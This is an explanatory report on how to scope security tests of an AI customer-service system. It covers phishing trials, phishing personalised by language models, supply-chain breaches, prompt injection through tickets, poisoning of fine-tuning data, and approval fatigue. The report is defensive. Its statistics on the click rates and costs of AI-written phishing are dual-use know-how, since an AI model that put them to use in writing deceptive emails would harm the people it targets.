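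The arrests took place on 11 September 2019. According to KrebsOnSecurity, the two men faced burglary charges and bail of $100,000. Prosecutors later reduced the charges to trespass, and on 30 January 2020 Coalfire's *Cybersecurity Testing Team Exonerated after Iowa Arrests* (2020) announced that the county attorney had dismissed the charges. The testers sued the county and its sheriff in 2021. *County pays $600,000 to pentesters it arrested for assessing courthouse security* (Goodin, 2026) reports that the county settled the case for $600,000, more than six years after the arrests.

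The client and the testers understood the contract differently. The rules of engagement allowed physical attacks, including lockpicking, if they caused no significant damage, according to a summary of Goodin's report. But SC Magazine reported that the Judicial Branch told the press it had not anticipated "the forced entry into a building". Coalfire then said that it and the court administration had interpreted the scope differently, according to KGLO's *Security company issues statement on courthouse break ins*.

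A state body had bought the test, but the sheriff who had the testers arrested was a county official. The settlement left open whether the state could authorise a night-time entry into a county courthouse. To avoid depending on the answer, testers can ask both the client and whoever controls the building to sign the letter, and insist that it mention any plan to pick locks at night. The client can also tell the head of the local police in advance. In a rented office, the shop would need the landlord's agreement for the lobby and stairs, and the landlord's guards would need to know whom to call.

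De Mercurio and Wynn write that Iowa afterwards severely restricted this kind of testing. They have an obvious interest in opposing the restrictions, but they also report getting into every building they tested, often by trivial means. If that is right, the buildings have known weaknesses, and the restrictions limit the work of the people most likely to report them.

### Why clients buy these tests separately

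The shop's contract permits testers to attack its systems, but its receptionist has not agreed to be tested. Asking employees for consent just before a test would put them on their guard and spoil the result. TU Braunschweig and UC San Diego Health both told staff that such exercises take place but did not give the dates. Czybik and colleagues thought that even this warning biased their results, but TU Braunschweig's administration and personnel council required it. UC San Diego Health also assured employees that their performance would not affect their jobs.

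Under European data protection law, a record of which employee clicked a simulated phishing link is personal data, so the employer needs a lawful basis for collecting it and has to decide who may see it and when to delete it. Employment law may limit what a manager can do with the record, and in some countries the employer must consult staff representatives before the test. These preparations can easily take longer than a four-day penetration test.

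A different department usually fixes the problem, too. If testers persuade a support employee to change a customer's email address over the phone, the support manager has to write a new procedure for checking callers. If a door doesn't close properly, the landlord has to repair it. Someone who commissioned a test of the support assistant may have no influence over the manager or the landlord.

Staff tests can also damage relations at work. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), a study that included interviews with 25 employees, notes that security professionals see phishing exercises as a possible source of conflict. Ho and colleagues found more mixed results in earlier research. In several studies, employees who volunteered for interviews viewed the exercises favourably, though volunteers may be the people who minded them least. Other studies described stress and fatigue from too many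 warnings.

These are reasons to test staff under a separate contract, not to leave them untested. The guide on Zeltser's website argues that a client who never tests its staff ignores a threat that may greatly affect its risk. The drawback of separate tests is that if one firm obtains an engineer's password by email and another attacks the training pipeline a month later, neither test shows the whole attack unless someone gives the second firm the password, or at least tells it that an employee gave one away.

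### What phishing trials have measured

Training employees who fail phishing tests, as many employers do, made little difference in a trial at UC San Diego Health. The 19,789 employees in the trial each received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months in 2023. The organisation randomly assigned them to one of four kinds of training or to a control group, whose members saw only an error page if they clicked. Ho and colleagues (2025) found that the trained groups clicked 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group on average.

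Over half of the training sessions ended within 10 seconds, and fewer than a quarter of users formally completed the material. Those who completed interactive lessons were 19 per cent less likely to click on a later email, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. The compulsory annual security course had no measurable effect, since employees who had just taken it failed about as often as those who were overdue.

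The false story in an email affected the click rate far more than the training did. An email about an Outlook password got clicks from 1.8 per cent of recipients, and one about holiday policy got clicks from 30.8 per cent. A company that sent the first in spring and the second in autumn would see its click rate rise 17-fold without any change in its staff. Buyers should therefore distrust a report of a falling click rate unless the test used a control group or at least repeated the same emails.

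An older trial in a large company, *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), suggests that training can do harm. Half of the participants saw a training page after falling for an email. In that half, 801 people clicked on two or more emails, compared with 647 in the other half. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* describes overconfidence as a possible side effect of such training, which might explain the result. The two trials found effects in opposite directions, but neither found a large benefit.

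Language models have made it easy to write a different phishing email for every employee. Czybik and colleagues used locally run models to search the web for each email address, build a short profile of the person and write an email to match. They compared these emails with ones that a researcher personalised by hand and with two generic emails, one written by a person and one by a model.

| Email | Delivered | Clicks | Click rate |
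|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 330 | 10.4% |
| Personalised by hand | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |
| Generic, written by AI | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Generic, written by a person | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |

The paper's figure of 10.0 per cent for the first row is a share of the 3,310 emails sent. The researcher did better than the models but needed seven minutes for each email, or about half an hour for each click. Sending all the AI-personalised emails would cost about $150, or 45 cents a click.

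Some of the difference in click rates between personalised and generic emails comes from who received them. Everyone who got a personalised email had some public information online, while most of those who got a generic one had none. In small control groups of people with public profiles, generic emails had click rates of 3.3 to 7.6 per cent. Personalisation still helped, but probably by less than the near-tripling in the headline comparison. On the other hand, the employees had been briefed, and the researchers deliberately used modest models. An attacker with a current model might do better, provided the emails got past a filter that the researchers had switched off for theirs.

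The models' emails worked best on employees with little or moderate public information and about half as well on those with the most. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, offer a possible reason. They showed 180 US workers fake emails written by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with four levels of detail about their jobs. Each extra level raised the odds that a participant would choose to open the link by 28 per cent, so the odds roughly doubled from the lowest level to the highest. But participants became suspicious when a detail was wrong or vague, or when a colleague would never have raised the subject by email. The workers knew the emails were fake and only said what they would do, so the study is better evidence about what makes a story believable than about how many people would click.

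Two smaller trials recorded real clicks. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, divided 101 participants into four groups. The click rate was 12 per cent for the control emails, 54 per cent for both human experts' emails and fully automated ones, and 56 per cent for AI emails with human help. With about 25 people in a group, each of the three higher figures could be off by 20 percentage points, so the trial can't show that AI matches experts exactly. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, sent 268 AI-written emails to 108 older volunteers, of whom 12 (11 per cent) clicked. The rates in the two trials differ too much to predict how the shop's own staff would respond.

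### Assuming that someone will click

The shop may not need a precise rate. The formula for repeated attempts to break the refund limit also gives the chance that at least one employee falls for an attack. If each of 200 employees independently has a 2 per cent chance of falling for it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 98 per cent.

| Employees who receive the email | 2% chance each | 10% chance each | 24% chance each |
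|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 65% | 94% |
| 50 | 64% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 200 | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A test that only checks whether anyone in a company of 200 will click a malicious link is therefore hardly worth buying. The testers can instead assume the breach, start from an employee's account and spend their time finding out what an intruder could do with it. Physical entry may be almost as predictable, if the Iowa testers' experience is typical.

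The assumption that employees act independently is questionable, because they all read the same story. Suppose a story has a 50 per cent chance of fooling 4 per cent of employees and a 50 per cent chance of fooling nobody, perhaps because it mentions a system the company has just replaced. The average is still 2 per cent, but the chance that at least one of 200 employees falls for it is only about 50 per cent. But attackers can try another story the next week. At UC San Diego Health, 9.7 per cent of employees had clicked after one month and 56 per cent after eight.

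The arithmetic is least reliable for small groups. If only ten people at the shop can approve training examples, one email that each has a 2 per cent chance of clicking will probably fail. The shop might still assume that an attacker controls one of these accounts, because a determined attacker would write to each person by name, but that assumption is a judgement about attackers rather than a result of the formula. Even after a click, the attack can fail because the employee notices the false page before typing a password, or because the login requires a physical security key that the attacker doesn't have.

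Only a test that involves staff can measure how quickly they would raise the alarm, so the shop doesn't learn this when testers start from a ready-made account. Suppose an employee types a password into a fake login page at 9.04, a colleague reports the email at 9.10, and the security team blocks the account at 9.25. The intruder has had 21 minutes of access. If nobody reports the email, the intruder may have weeks, which is long enough to edit tickets before several fine-tuning runs.

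Personalised emails may discourage reporting. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, as emails included more personal detail, participants who would not have clicked became less likely to report them and more likely to delete them. Deleting an email protects the recipient but doesn't warn colleagues. The exercise at TU Braunschweig can't show whether employees would have reported suspicious messages, because the briefing told them to delete such messages. The shop could run a small exercise that ignores clicks and measures the time until the first report reaches the security team.

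### Attacks on suppliers' staff

Attackers may deceive a supplier's staff instead of the AI company's own. In November 2025, attackers sent phishing text messages to employees of Mixpanel, which supplied OpenAI with web analytics. SiliconANGLE's *Mixpanel breach compromises some OpenAI API users’ account data* (2025) reports that they used a text message to get into some of Mixpanel's internal systems. Mixpanel's *Our response to a recent security incident* says the company discovered the messages on 8 November. The attackers exported names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers of OpenAI API platform users and some ChatGPT users.

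According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), the attackers took no passwords, API keys or conversations and did not enter OpenAI's systems. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel. On 26 November, 17 days after Mixpanel learned of the intrusion, OpenAI published a warning to those affected that the stolen details could help someone write convincing false messages. An attacker with a list of developers who use a particular AI service, along with their organisations' account numbers, has much of the information needed to write the personalised emails described above.

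A second attack began with Jason Saayman, a software developer who maintains axios, a widely used JavaScript library for sending web requests. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the attackers posed as the founder of a well-known company and invited Saayman to a convincing workspace on Slack, a chat service for teams. According to Saayman's post-mortem, which Solar Designer (2026) quoted on a security mailing list, there was also a video meeting, and the attackers gained access to Saayman's computer. At the end of March 2026, two malicious versions of axios appeared on npm, the public repository of JavaScript packages. The Hacker News attributes the campaign to a North Korean group.

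OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) explains that an automated job at the company downloaded and ran one of these versions while preparing Mac applications, including ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex. The job had access to the certificate that Macs use to verify that an application comes from OpenAI. The company concluded from the order of the job's steps that the attackers had probably not obtained the certificate, but it replaced the certificate anyway and made its Mac users update their applications. It found no sign that anyone had reached user data or altered its software.

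No test of OpenAI's employees would have prevented either incident. OpenAI also couldn't have authorised anyone to deceive Saayman or Mixpanel's staff, who didn't work for it. It did control the automated job, and it traced the problem to two settings. The job identified a component by a label that can move to new code, and it accepted packages as soon as someone published them. The shop can test for the same weakness without lying to anyone, by putting a harmless new version of a library in a private copy of the package repository and checking whether the weekly fine-tuning job installs it. The shop can also ask suppliers that hold customers' details for evidence that they test their own staff, and send them less data.

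### Persuading a model and tiring out a person

People often describe prompt injection as social engineering of a model, since both rely on persuasive text. So if a contract's rules of engagement exclude "social engineering" without specifying the target, a cautious tester might ask whether a help article with a fake message from the manager is allowed. It should be, because the only target is software that the client owns. The sample from cph-sec avoids this problem by excluding social engineering "of staff".

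Some attacks target a person through the system. An attacker who can't get round the manager's approval for refunds above £50 could make the assistant send the manager hundreds of plausible requests, a few of them groundless. After an hour, the manager may approve them without reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. OWASP recommends testing whether approval fatigue, false urgency or deliberate confusion can defeat human checks that work under normal conditions. This advice appears among the exercises for AI agents, so OWASP treats the approver as part of the system under test. Ajayi also covers human oversight in the manual, and asks clients to list the actions that always require a person's approval.

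The testers first need to measure how often a manager approves groundless refunds under normal conditions. They could prepare 200 refund requests on the staging copy, 20 of them groundless, and send them to the manager at the usual pace over several days. They would then send a similar batch in one afternoon and compare how many groundless refunds the manager approved each time. Even a low error rate helps an attacker who can keep trying. If a tired manager wrongly approves one groundless request in 20, an attacker who submits 14 has a better than even chance of getting at least one through.

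The managers can agree to take part, knowing that some requests are false but not which ones, so the testers don't need to deceive them about the exercise itself. Volunteers will probably read more carefully than usual, so the result may understate the problem. The report should give the error rate of the approval step and leave out names. Unlike a phishing test, this one leads mostly to changes in software. Developers can limit how many requests the assistant sends, show the order record beside each request, or reject groundless refunds in code before a manager sees them. The team that commissions the test can make those changes itself, which is a good reason to include approval fatigue in the ordinary penetration test.

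Other cases depend on whether an employee who hasn't agreed to take part would believe something false.

| What the tester does | Whom the tester misleads | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Hides instructions in a chat message or help article | The model | Ordinary penetration test |
| Overloads managers who have agreed to take part | Informed volunteers | Ordinary penetration test, if the scope names the approval step |
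| Files harmless marked tickets that unsuspecting staff process | Support staff, slightly | Pipeline test, once the support manager approves |
| Makes the assistant write a false message to an employee | The model, then possibly the employee | Ordinary test if the message goes to a test mailbox; otherwise social engineering test |
| Telephones support staff and poses as a customer | Support staff | Social engineering test |

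The fourth row will matter more as companies give AI agents access to email and internal chat. Employees already trust messages from the shop's own assistant, and those messages pass any filter that looks for outside addresses. To show that an outsider can trigger such a message, testers can have the assistant send one to a mailbox that only they read. Testing whether an employee would act on it requires the same approvals as any other false email.

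## How the excluded areas are passed to separate engagements

Moving the staff or pipeline test to another contract helps only if somebody orders the test. The client can keep track with a coverage register, a table that lists each part of a system, its owner, the engagement that tests it, and the date and result of the last test. The client has to maintain the register because each testing firm knows only its own contract.

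### Listing the parts and finding an owner for each

The list should start from the system itself, since old reports omit any part nobody has tested. An engineer at the online shop could follow one customer's message from the chat page to the payment system, then one ticket from the support inbox to the released weights, and write down every program, account, data store and person along the way.

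Some testing firms already make the client write part of this list. Praetorian's *Rules of Engagement (RoE) for Continuous Internal Security Testing* puts every asset in scope unless the client uploads a text file of exclusions. This prevents a server from being left out by oversight, as the shop's fine-tuning was. But the file identifies assets by network address or hostname, so it can't list how support staff choose the replies that the model learns from.

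The table is the shop's register as it might stand in December 2026. All the dates, results and person-days are illustrative.

| Part | Engagement | Owner | Last test and result | Next test | Person-days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat page, API, help-article search | AI penetration test | Web team lead | October 2026: two serious flaws, both fixed | October 2027 | 9 |
| Refund tool and other source code | Source code review | Payments lead | September 2026: no refund limit in the code, fixed | After the next change to the tool | 2 |
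| Cloud accounts and build system | Configuration review | Infrastructure lead | June 2026: one account with too many rights, not fixed | January 2027 | 4 |
| Ticket export | None | None | Never tested | None | 2 |
| Labelling, fine-tuning job, stored weights | Pipeline test | Head of machine learning | Never tested | February 2027 | 6 |
| Published base model | Examination of the weights | Head of machine learning | Never tested | February 2027 | 2 |
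| Support staff and engineers | Social engineering test | Support manager | March 2025: first report after 50 minutes | April 2027 | 5 |
| Offices | Physical test | Facilities manager | Never tested | April 2027 | 3 |
| Cloud host's data centre | Host's own audits | Supplier manager | May 2026: manager read the audit report | May 2027 | 1 |

The total is 34 person-days, of which the first three rows take 15. *Pentest-Report ExpressVPN ExpressAI Client, Crypto & Infrastructure 03.2026* (Heiderich, Bleichenbacher and colleagues, 2026) describes a real test with coverage similar to those three rows, which took 22 days. Five testers from the security firm Cure53 attacked ExpressAI, an AI chat service, audited its code and reviewed its cloud configuration under one contract. ExpressAI's elaborate encryption of conversations gave them more to check than the shop's assistant would.

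The ticket export has no owner. Suppose a contractor wrote the script that copies tickets out of the support software every week, and then left. The support manager is responsible for the tickets and the head of machine learning for the training file, and each assumes that the other looks after the script. Nobody can authorise a test of it or pay for the two days, and when the October testers find that the chat API can reach the ticket store, there is no obvious person to tell. The gap also weakens the February pipeline test, because its testers can start from the finished training file but can't check how a stranger's ticket gets into it. That route is the only one open to every customer.

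A senior manager therefore has to name an owner. Until then, the shop could stop training on new tickets and keep its last approved model, or a manager could accept the risk in writing.

Readers can easily overlook an empty row beside one that records a serious flaw. OWASP therefore tells testers to set minimum coverage before they start, including which layers they will test and how deeply. It also tells them to report every threat category they left untested, because "coverage gaps are findings". OWASP applies the same rule to any untested route by which documents enter a retrieval system. Under this rule, the October report would list the ticket export as a finding, and the shop would have to give it a priority and a deadline like any other. Testers can't rate the severity of a flaw they haven't looked for, so they can instead rate what an attacker would gain if the untested part failed.

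### Choosing the order of tests

NIST advises organisations to assess a high-impact system before a moderate-impact one, unless only the moderate-impact one is overdue. Nobody has tested the shop's fine-tuning job or its offices. The fine-tuning job goes first because a corrupted model could do more damage than an intruder in the offices. NIST also suggests waiting if the system is about to get a major upgrade. A known weakness can justify testing early to confirm it or later to confirm the repair. The shop should probably remove the excess rights from its cloud account before February. Otherwise the pipeline testers may spend their six days rediscovering a problem the shop has known about since June.

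Some tests also produce information that other tests need. Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025), in *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, describe how a Trail of Bits team ordered its work on a Meta service that summarises WhatsApp messages with AI and is meant to keep them hidden even from Meta. The team first spent two engineer-weeks on the design, listing the components, the boundaries between them and the possible attackers. It then spent six engineer-weeks on the infrastructure and four on the code, in parallel. Both reviews could use the same threat model, in which the attackers included Meta employees with physical access to the servers. After Meta made repairs, the team returned twice to check them, for a total of five engineer-days. The firm's summary, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Trail of Bits, 2025), reports 28 findings, eight of high severity.

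The shop could follow the same pattern by starting with a threat model and reviewing the code and cloud settings before anyone attacks the running system. The staff test comes late because it needs many approvals, so the support manager should start asking for them at the beginning.

### When a tester reaches an excluded system

When the October testers find that the chat API can reach the ticket store, they should record the time, the request and the response, stop following that route and notify the client's contact. They should keep the list of files as evidence without opening any of them, and continue testing the systems in scope.

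Testers should report more serious findings sooner. MHCLG, the British housing ministry, expects the lead tester to report critical vulnerabilities immediately and recommends a meeting at the end of each day to discuss the rest. The contact can extend the contract in writing, pass the finding to another engagement or have the access closed.

A tester may also come across signs of a real intruder. NIST wants the assessment plan to settle whether testing should then stop, when it may restart and who decides. The plan should name a main and an alternate contact on each side, in case the main contact can't be reached. It should also list the network addresses that the testers work from, because without them the shop's staff would struggle to tell the testers' activity from the intruder's in the logs.

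### Passing findings to the next team

The contact passes each finding to the owner of the relevant row, who gives it to the next testing team. That team needs to know what access the earlier testers gained, how they gained it, and what the shop has repaired since. Without the list of repairs, the team may try to repeat an attack that no longer works. ExpressVPN, for example, fixed several flaws while Cure53 was still testing.

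If an engineer reveals a password in a phishing test, the client should cancel it and create a test account with the same rights for the next team. NIST recommends a separate account for each assessor who needs administrator rights, so that the client can monitor the accounts and close them afterwards. If different firms carry out the engagements, their contracts must let the client share one firm's report with another.

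OpenAI has to sort findings in a similar way when outsiders submit them through its bug bounties, which reward people for reporting flaws. In March 2026, it added a Safety Bug Bounty to its existing Security Bug Bounty (OpenAI, 2026). The new programme covers risks of abuse and harm that don't count as conventional security vulnerabilities, such as text on a web page that hijacks a user's AI agent. Flaws that give someone access beyond their permissions belong in the security programme. Staff from both programmes assess the submissions and may move a report from one to the other, depending on its scope and on who is responsible for the problem.

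Some reports may still fit neither programme. The safety programme accepts reports of hijacked agents only if the attack works at least half the time, so it would reject one that works in 40 per cent of attempts, even though an attacker could just try again. It also excludes jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions, though OpenAI occasionally runs private programmes for particular harms such as biological risks. OpenAI's announcement describes a sensible procedure but gives no figures for rerouted reports, so it doesn't show how well the procedure works.

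The shop could copy the idea by setting up a single address for all out-of-scope findings and having one person look up the owner of each in the register. That person would be unable to reroute findings about the ticket export, because there is nobody to receive them.

### Limitation statements in reports

Customers and directors usually see a test report and not the register, so they depend on what the report states about its limits. A weak statement for the October test might read:

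> The testers had limited time, and further vulnerabilities may exist.

This is true of every test and gives the reader nothing to act on. A useful statement would be specific:

> The testers did not examine the ticket export, the fine-tuning job or the stored weights, which were outside the contract. On 14 October they found that the chat API could list files in the ticket store, but they did not open or change any. If an outsider can also write to the store, the next fine-tuning run could produce an altered model. The results apply to the model version of 12 October. The ticket export has no owner or test date.

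A director who reads the second version knows which question to ask and can see that nobody is working on it.

Real reports often contain both kinds of statement. In *Security and Privacy Assessment*, Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues (2025) describe a 115-person-day review of the same WhatsApp service by another firm, NCC Group. Their limitations begin with the general remark that "no such review could ever be exhaustive". They then say specifically that the code might change before the public launch, and that the review left out the software's many dependencies and outside companies' services.

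Hess and colleagues state that they did not attempt physical tampering, review security features that Meta had only proposed, examine software from outside companies, or fully analyse the open-source software that runs the language model. They also recommend later reviews, including a review of the graphics processor checks once Meta has finished building those checks. A client can copy such a list of limits into its register almost word for word.

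Both independent reviews of the WhatsApp service left out Fastly, which relays users' requests so that Meta can't tell who sent them, and Cloudflare, which keeps a public log of the software that Meta runs. Bakos Lang and colleagues concluded that attackers could not single out individual users, provided that Meta doesn't collude with companies such as these. Fastly and Cloudflare may well test their own services, but someone who knew of the two reviews could easily assume that at least one had covered them.

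### Changes that call for a new test

A date in the register isn't enough, because the system can change before then. The UK Health Security Agency's *Penetration testing* requires its teams to test before the first release, at least once a year, and after any significant change to the architecture. It also recommends reviewing the scope regularly, since last year's list won't include new components.

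Those rules suit ordinary software better than the shop's model, because weekly fine-tuning doesn't change the architecture and so never triggers a new test. The shop can't run a nine-day test every week, but it can automatically rerun a stored set of attacks on each new version. This follows OWASP's advice to repeat tests regularly and at least before deployment. The test copy should have the same prompts, tools and permissions as the live assistant, because otherwise a pass is weak evidence that the live assistant would resist the same attacks.

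| Change | What the shop should repeat |
|---|---|
| Weekly fine-tuning | Stored attacks on the new version, before release |
| New base model | AI penetration test and examination of the weights |
| New tool, or a higher refund limit | Code review of the tool and direct calls to it |
| New source of tickets or articles | Test of how an outsider could write to that source |
| New supplier with access to data | Test that starts with the supplier's access |
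| Repair of a serious flaw | The original attack and close variations on it |
| Departure of an owner | No test, but someone must take over the row |

People forget rules like these when a release is late. The shop can build the weekly check into its release script, so that models that fail the check never reach the live servers. A person has to notice the other changes, and the natural choice is whoever approves new tools and suppliers.

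### The Drift breach

Even if every part has an owner and a recent test, it's possible that nobody has tried to get from one part to another. This is the main objection to separate engagements, because attackers move between parts. One did so in 2025 through Drift, an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites.

Drift belongs to the software company Salesloft. Many customers had connected it to Salesforce, where they kept their sales and support records. The connection relied on OAuth tokens, which let one program use an account in another without a password. According to Clari/Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the intruder had access to Salesloft's GitHub account, where the company kept its code, from March to June 2025. The intruder downloaded material from several repositories, added a guest user and set up automated jobs, then entered Drift's AWS cloud environment and took the customers'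 tokens.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that from 8 to 18 August the intruder used the tokens to export large amounts of data from customers' Salesforce accounts, then searched it for passwords and cloud keys that might open other systems. Other stolen tokens gave access to email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the Drift tokens on 20 August, about five months after the intrusion began. Google's researchers told The Hacker News (2025) that they knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

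How the intruder got from GitHub to AWS is the least certain part of the story. CyberScoop reported that Salesloft had not explained how the intruder got into either one. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) assumes that the repositories contained AWS keys. A later summary by Mandiant, which investigated for Salesloft, is consistent with that assumption. Mandiant found that the intruder had searched for secrets on GitHub and stolen some, along with code, but the summary doesn't identify the one that gave access to AWS.

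SpecterOps argues that each step looks harmless on its own. Developers normally have permission to read a repository, but if it contains a cloud key, that permission also gives them control of a cloud account, and through it the tokens and the customers' records. SpecterOps also says that no single team is responsible for mapping such connections. The company sells software that maps them, but the Drift breach supports its point.

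The breach is weaker evidence that separate tests fail. Without a record of what Salesloft had tested before March 2025, nobody can tell whether its testers missed the connections or never had permission to look. Separate tests could also have broken the chain, because removing any one link stops the attack. Suppose an attack has three links, and each of three separate teams has a 50 per cent chance of finding the link in its own area. If the owners repair everything the teams find, the chance that the whole chain stays open is 0.5³, or 12.5 per cent.

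But owners don't repair everything that is found. If each link looks minor and they fix only one in five, the chance of removing any given link falls to 10 per cent, and the chain stays open with probability 0.9³, or about 73 per cent. On these invented numbers, recognising that the links form a chain matters more than finding them. A reviewer may rate an old cloud key in the code as untidy, while someone who knows that it leads to hundreds of customers' tokens would cancel it the same day.

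### The case for joint tests

Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that the teams who attack AI models and the teams who attack conventional software should merge, because attackers look for the weakest point, whichever kind of component it is in. They cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on conventional ones. None of the conventional teams exploited an AI component, and the papers on AI teams described no network scanning or conventional exploits. The review covers only published research, but commercial practice is more mixed, as Cure53's work on ExpressAI shows.

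They also point out that a system can be unsafe even when its components are safe, or the reverse. For instance, a refund limit in the shop's code contains the damage if the model follows malicious instructions in a help article. Testing only the model may therefore lead a team to exaggerate the danger, while a team that tests only the code may never learn why the limit matters.

Sinha and colleagues acknowledge an opposing view, that AI systems differ in kind from other software and that borrowing cybersecurity's structure could hold the new field back. People who take this view want separate bug bounties and reporting centres for AI flaws. OpenAI's arrangement is a compromise, with two programmes and staff who move reports between them.

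Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, recommend testing both the model itself and the whole system, from its conception to its retirement. They say testers should reassess the system's risks when they find a weakness in the model, and choose which attacks to try on the model based on how people use the system. They advise organisations to begin by mapping the tests they already do, to see what is missing. They concede that their proposal is hard to coordinate, that methods from cybersecurity may not transfer to AI, and that suitable tools don't yet exist.

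The shop could get much of what Majumdar and colleagues ask for from separate engagements, if it kept a good register and the testers read each other's reports. Sinha and colleagues go further, but their argument concerns AI and ordinary software. It is a good reason to put the model, the refund code and the cloud accounts into one contract, but a weaker reason to add the office locks. Neither paper measures whether joint tests find more than separate ones for the same money.

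One of Cure53's three high-severity findings was a flaw in ExpressAI's backend that could alter the configuration of the enclave, the protected environment where the service handles private conversations. The backend and the enclave were in separate work packages, but the same team tested both. A firm hired to test only the backend might not have traced the flaw into the enclave.

### Assumed-breach tests and full exercises

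A client can test whether an attack could move from one engagement's area to another's without combining all the engagements. An assumed-breach test can start with access to one area and try to reach the other. The table gives some starting positions for the shop.

| What the testers receive | What it stands for | What they try to do |
|---|---|---|
| Read access to the code repository | A stolen developer's token | Reach the cloud accounts |
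| A support employee's account | A successful phishing email | Get a bad reply into the training file |
| Read access to the help-article index | A leaked database password | Recover articles that customers may not see |
| Direct access to the refund tool | A model that obeys the attacker completely | Obtain a groundless refund |
| A supplier's token | A breach at the supplier | Copy customers' details unnoticed |

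The tests of the article index and the refund tool follow OWASP's advice. A search index often stores each passage as a list of numbers, and OWASP recommends checking whether someone who copies the numbers can reconstruct the text. It also recommends sending crafted requests directly to a tool's controls.

To set up such a test, the shop creates an account for each tester, plants dummy files for them to find and agrees on where they must stop. The account should have the same rights as a real long-serving employee's. A new account made from the official template would lack the old permissions that nobody remembered to remove, which an intruder could exploit.

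These tests are cheaper than a full red team exercise that includes staff and premises. If a full exercise took 30 person-days and each assumed-breach test took three (both figures are invented), the shop could test ten crossings with the labor needed for one exercise. It could still run a full exercise every few years, as regulators require of some financial firms, to see whether staff notice an attack as it moves from one area to the next. A test of a single crossing can't show this.

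This combination has gaps too. The nine parts in the shop's register have 72 possible crossings, counting each direction separately. Testing them all at three days each would take 216 person-days, over six times the total in the register. The shop can rule out most of them as unrealistic, such as going from the published base model to the office locks, but it has to choose among the rest. A full exercise doesn't solve this, because a red team needs only one route and may never try the others. The Drift intrusion lasted five months, and neither kind of test usually runs that long, so neither shows whether the shop would notice a patient intruder.

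The choice of starting positions also depends on what the client already suspects. A company that used Drift had no right to authorise an attack on Salesloft, but Salesforce's rules allowed it to give testers the same access to its own records that Drift had. The testers might well have found passwords in old support cases. SpecterOps thinks most customers saw Drift as just an approved app, and a company that saw it that way had no reason to order the test.

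## What standards, laws and AI developers require for the excluded areas

A regulator, customer or certifier may require a company to test an area even if the company sees no reason to. Some of these requirements cover staff, fewer cover premises or training data, and several let the company decide what to test.

### NIST's catalogue of controls

Many rules for suppliers to the US government draw on NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, a catalogue of safeguards with a separate entry for each kind of test. Penetration testing is control CA-8. Open Security Architecture, a site that reproduces the catalogue, lists three additions to this control: an independent testing team, red team exercises, and facility penetration testing, in which testers try to get into a building. Code review is in a different part of the catalogue, which covers system development.

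NIST's catalogue of security controls lists exercises that deceive staff under training. It describes them as "no-notice social engineering attempts" to obtain information or access, or to show what would have happened if an employee had opened a malicious attachment. A company that follows the catalogue could leave these exercises to whoever runs its security courses, and its penetration testers might never see the results.

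The penetration testing requirement is one sentence with two blanks, for how often the organisation tests and which systems it tests. The shop could fill them in with "once a year" and "the chat page and API". Its October test would then meet the requirement, even though nobody had tested the fine-tuning job or the offices. An assessor could still argue that the shop chose its systems badly.

Red team exercises and facility tests are optional even for high-impact systems. NIST groups its controls into baselines for systems of low, moderate and high impact. Its penetration testing control, CA-8, has three possible additions: an independent testing team, red team exercises and facility tests. Open Security Architecture's copy of the control includes only the independent team in a baseline, the high one. *CA-8 Penetration Testing*, another copy of NIST's text, explains why an organization might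 still add red team exercises. Ordinary penetration tests may be "primarily laboratory-based", while red team exercises can reflect real conditions.

NIST wrote these controls for information systems in general, so a company must work out how they apply to training a model. One control calls for organisations to analyse changes in a separate test environment and look for "intentional malice" as well as flaws. Running the stored attacks on each new model before release would help the shop meet this control. NIST's separate publication on secure development for generative AI deals with training data directly.

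### FedRAMP's phishing rule and its replacement

US agencies buy many cloud services that hold a certificate from FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program. Guidance from FedRAMP (2022) made the penetration test for that certificate much broader than the usual scope for an AI product. It listed six mandatory lines of attack:

- a phishing email to the provider's administrators and the managers who might influence them
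- an attack from the internet on the cloud service
- an attack from a customer's account on the provider's own management systems
- an attack from one customer's account on another's
- an attack through the provider's mobile app, if it had one
- an attack through software that customers had to install

The phishing exercise was meant to "test user compliance, not email security", so the provider had to let the emails through its filters. Employees who fell for one reached a page that explained the trick. The assessors reported roles and totals without names and destroyed any passwords they had captured. They counted clicks by automated link checkers as failures, because the provider should have switched those checkers off. Ho and colleagues removed such clicks from their hospital trial, so the same exercise could produce a higher failure rate under FedRAMP's method.

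An independent assessor had to carry out the test, though for phishing it could instead evaluate a campaign run by someone else. The first test took place in the six months before the assessment report, and later tests at least every 12 months. Testers attacked the live service because development copies are "rarely identical to the production deployment". If the provider refused a social engineering test, the assessor had to record why, and could treat an untested line of attack as a high-risk finding.

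The shop's October test would not have met these requirements, because the testers used a staging copy and sent no emails to staff. But a provider could meet them without anyone attacking its offices. Although the guidance named unauthorised physical access as a threat and told the parties to agree on limits for physical tests, none of the six attacks began with someone entering a building, and none required a source code review or a test of model training.

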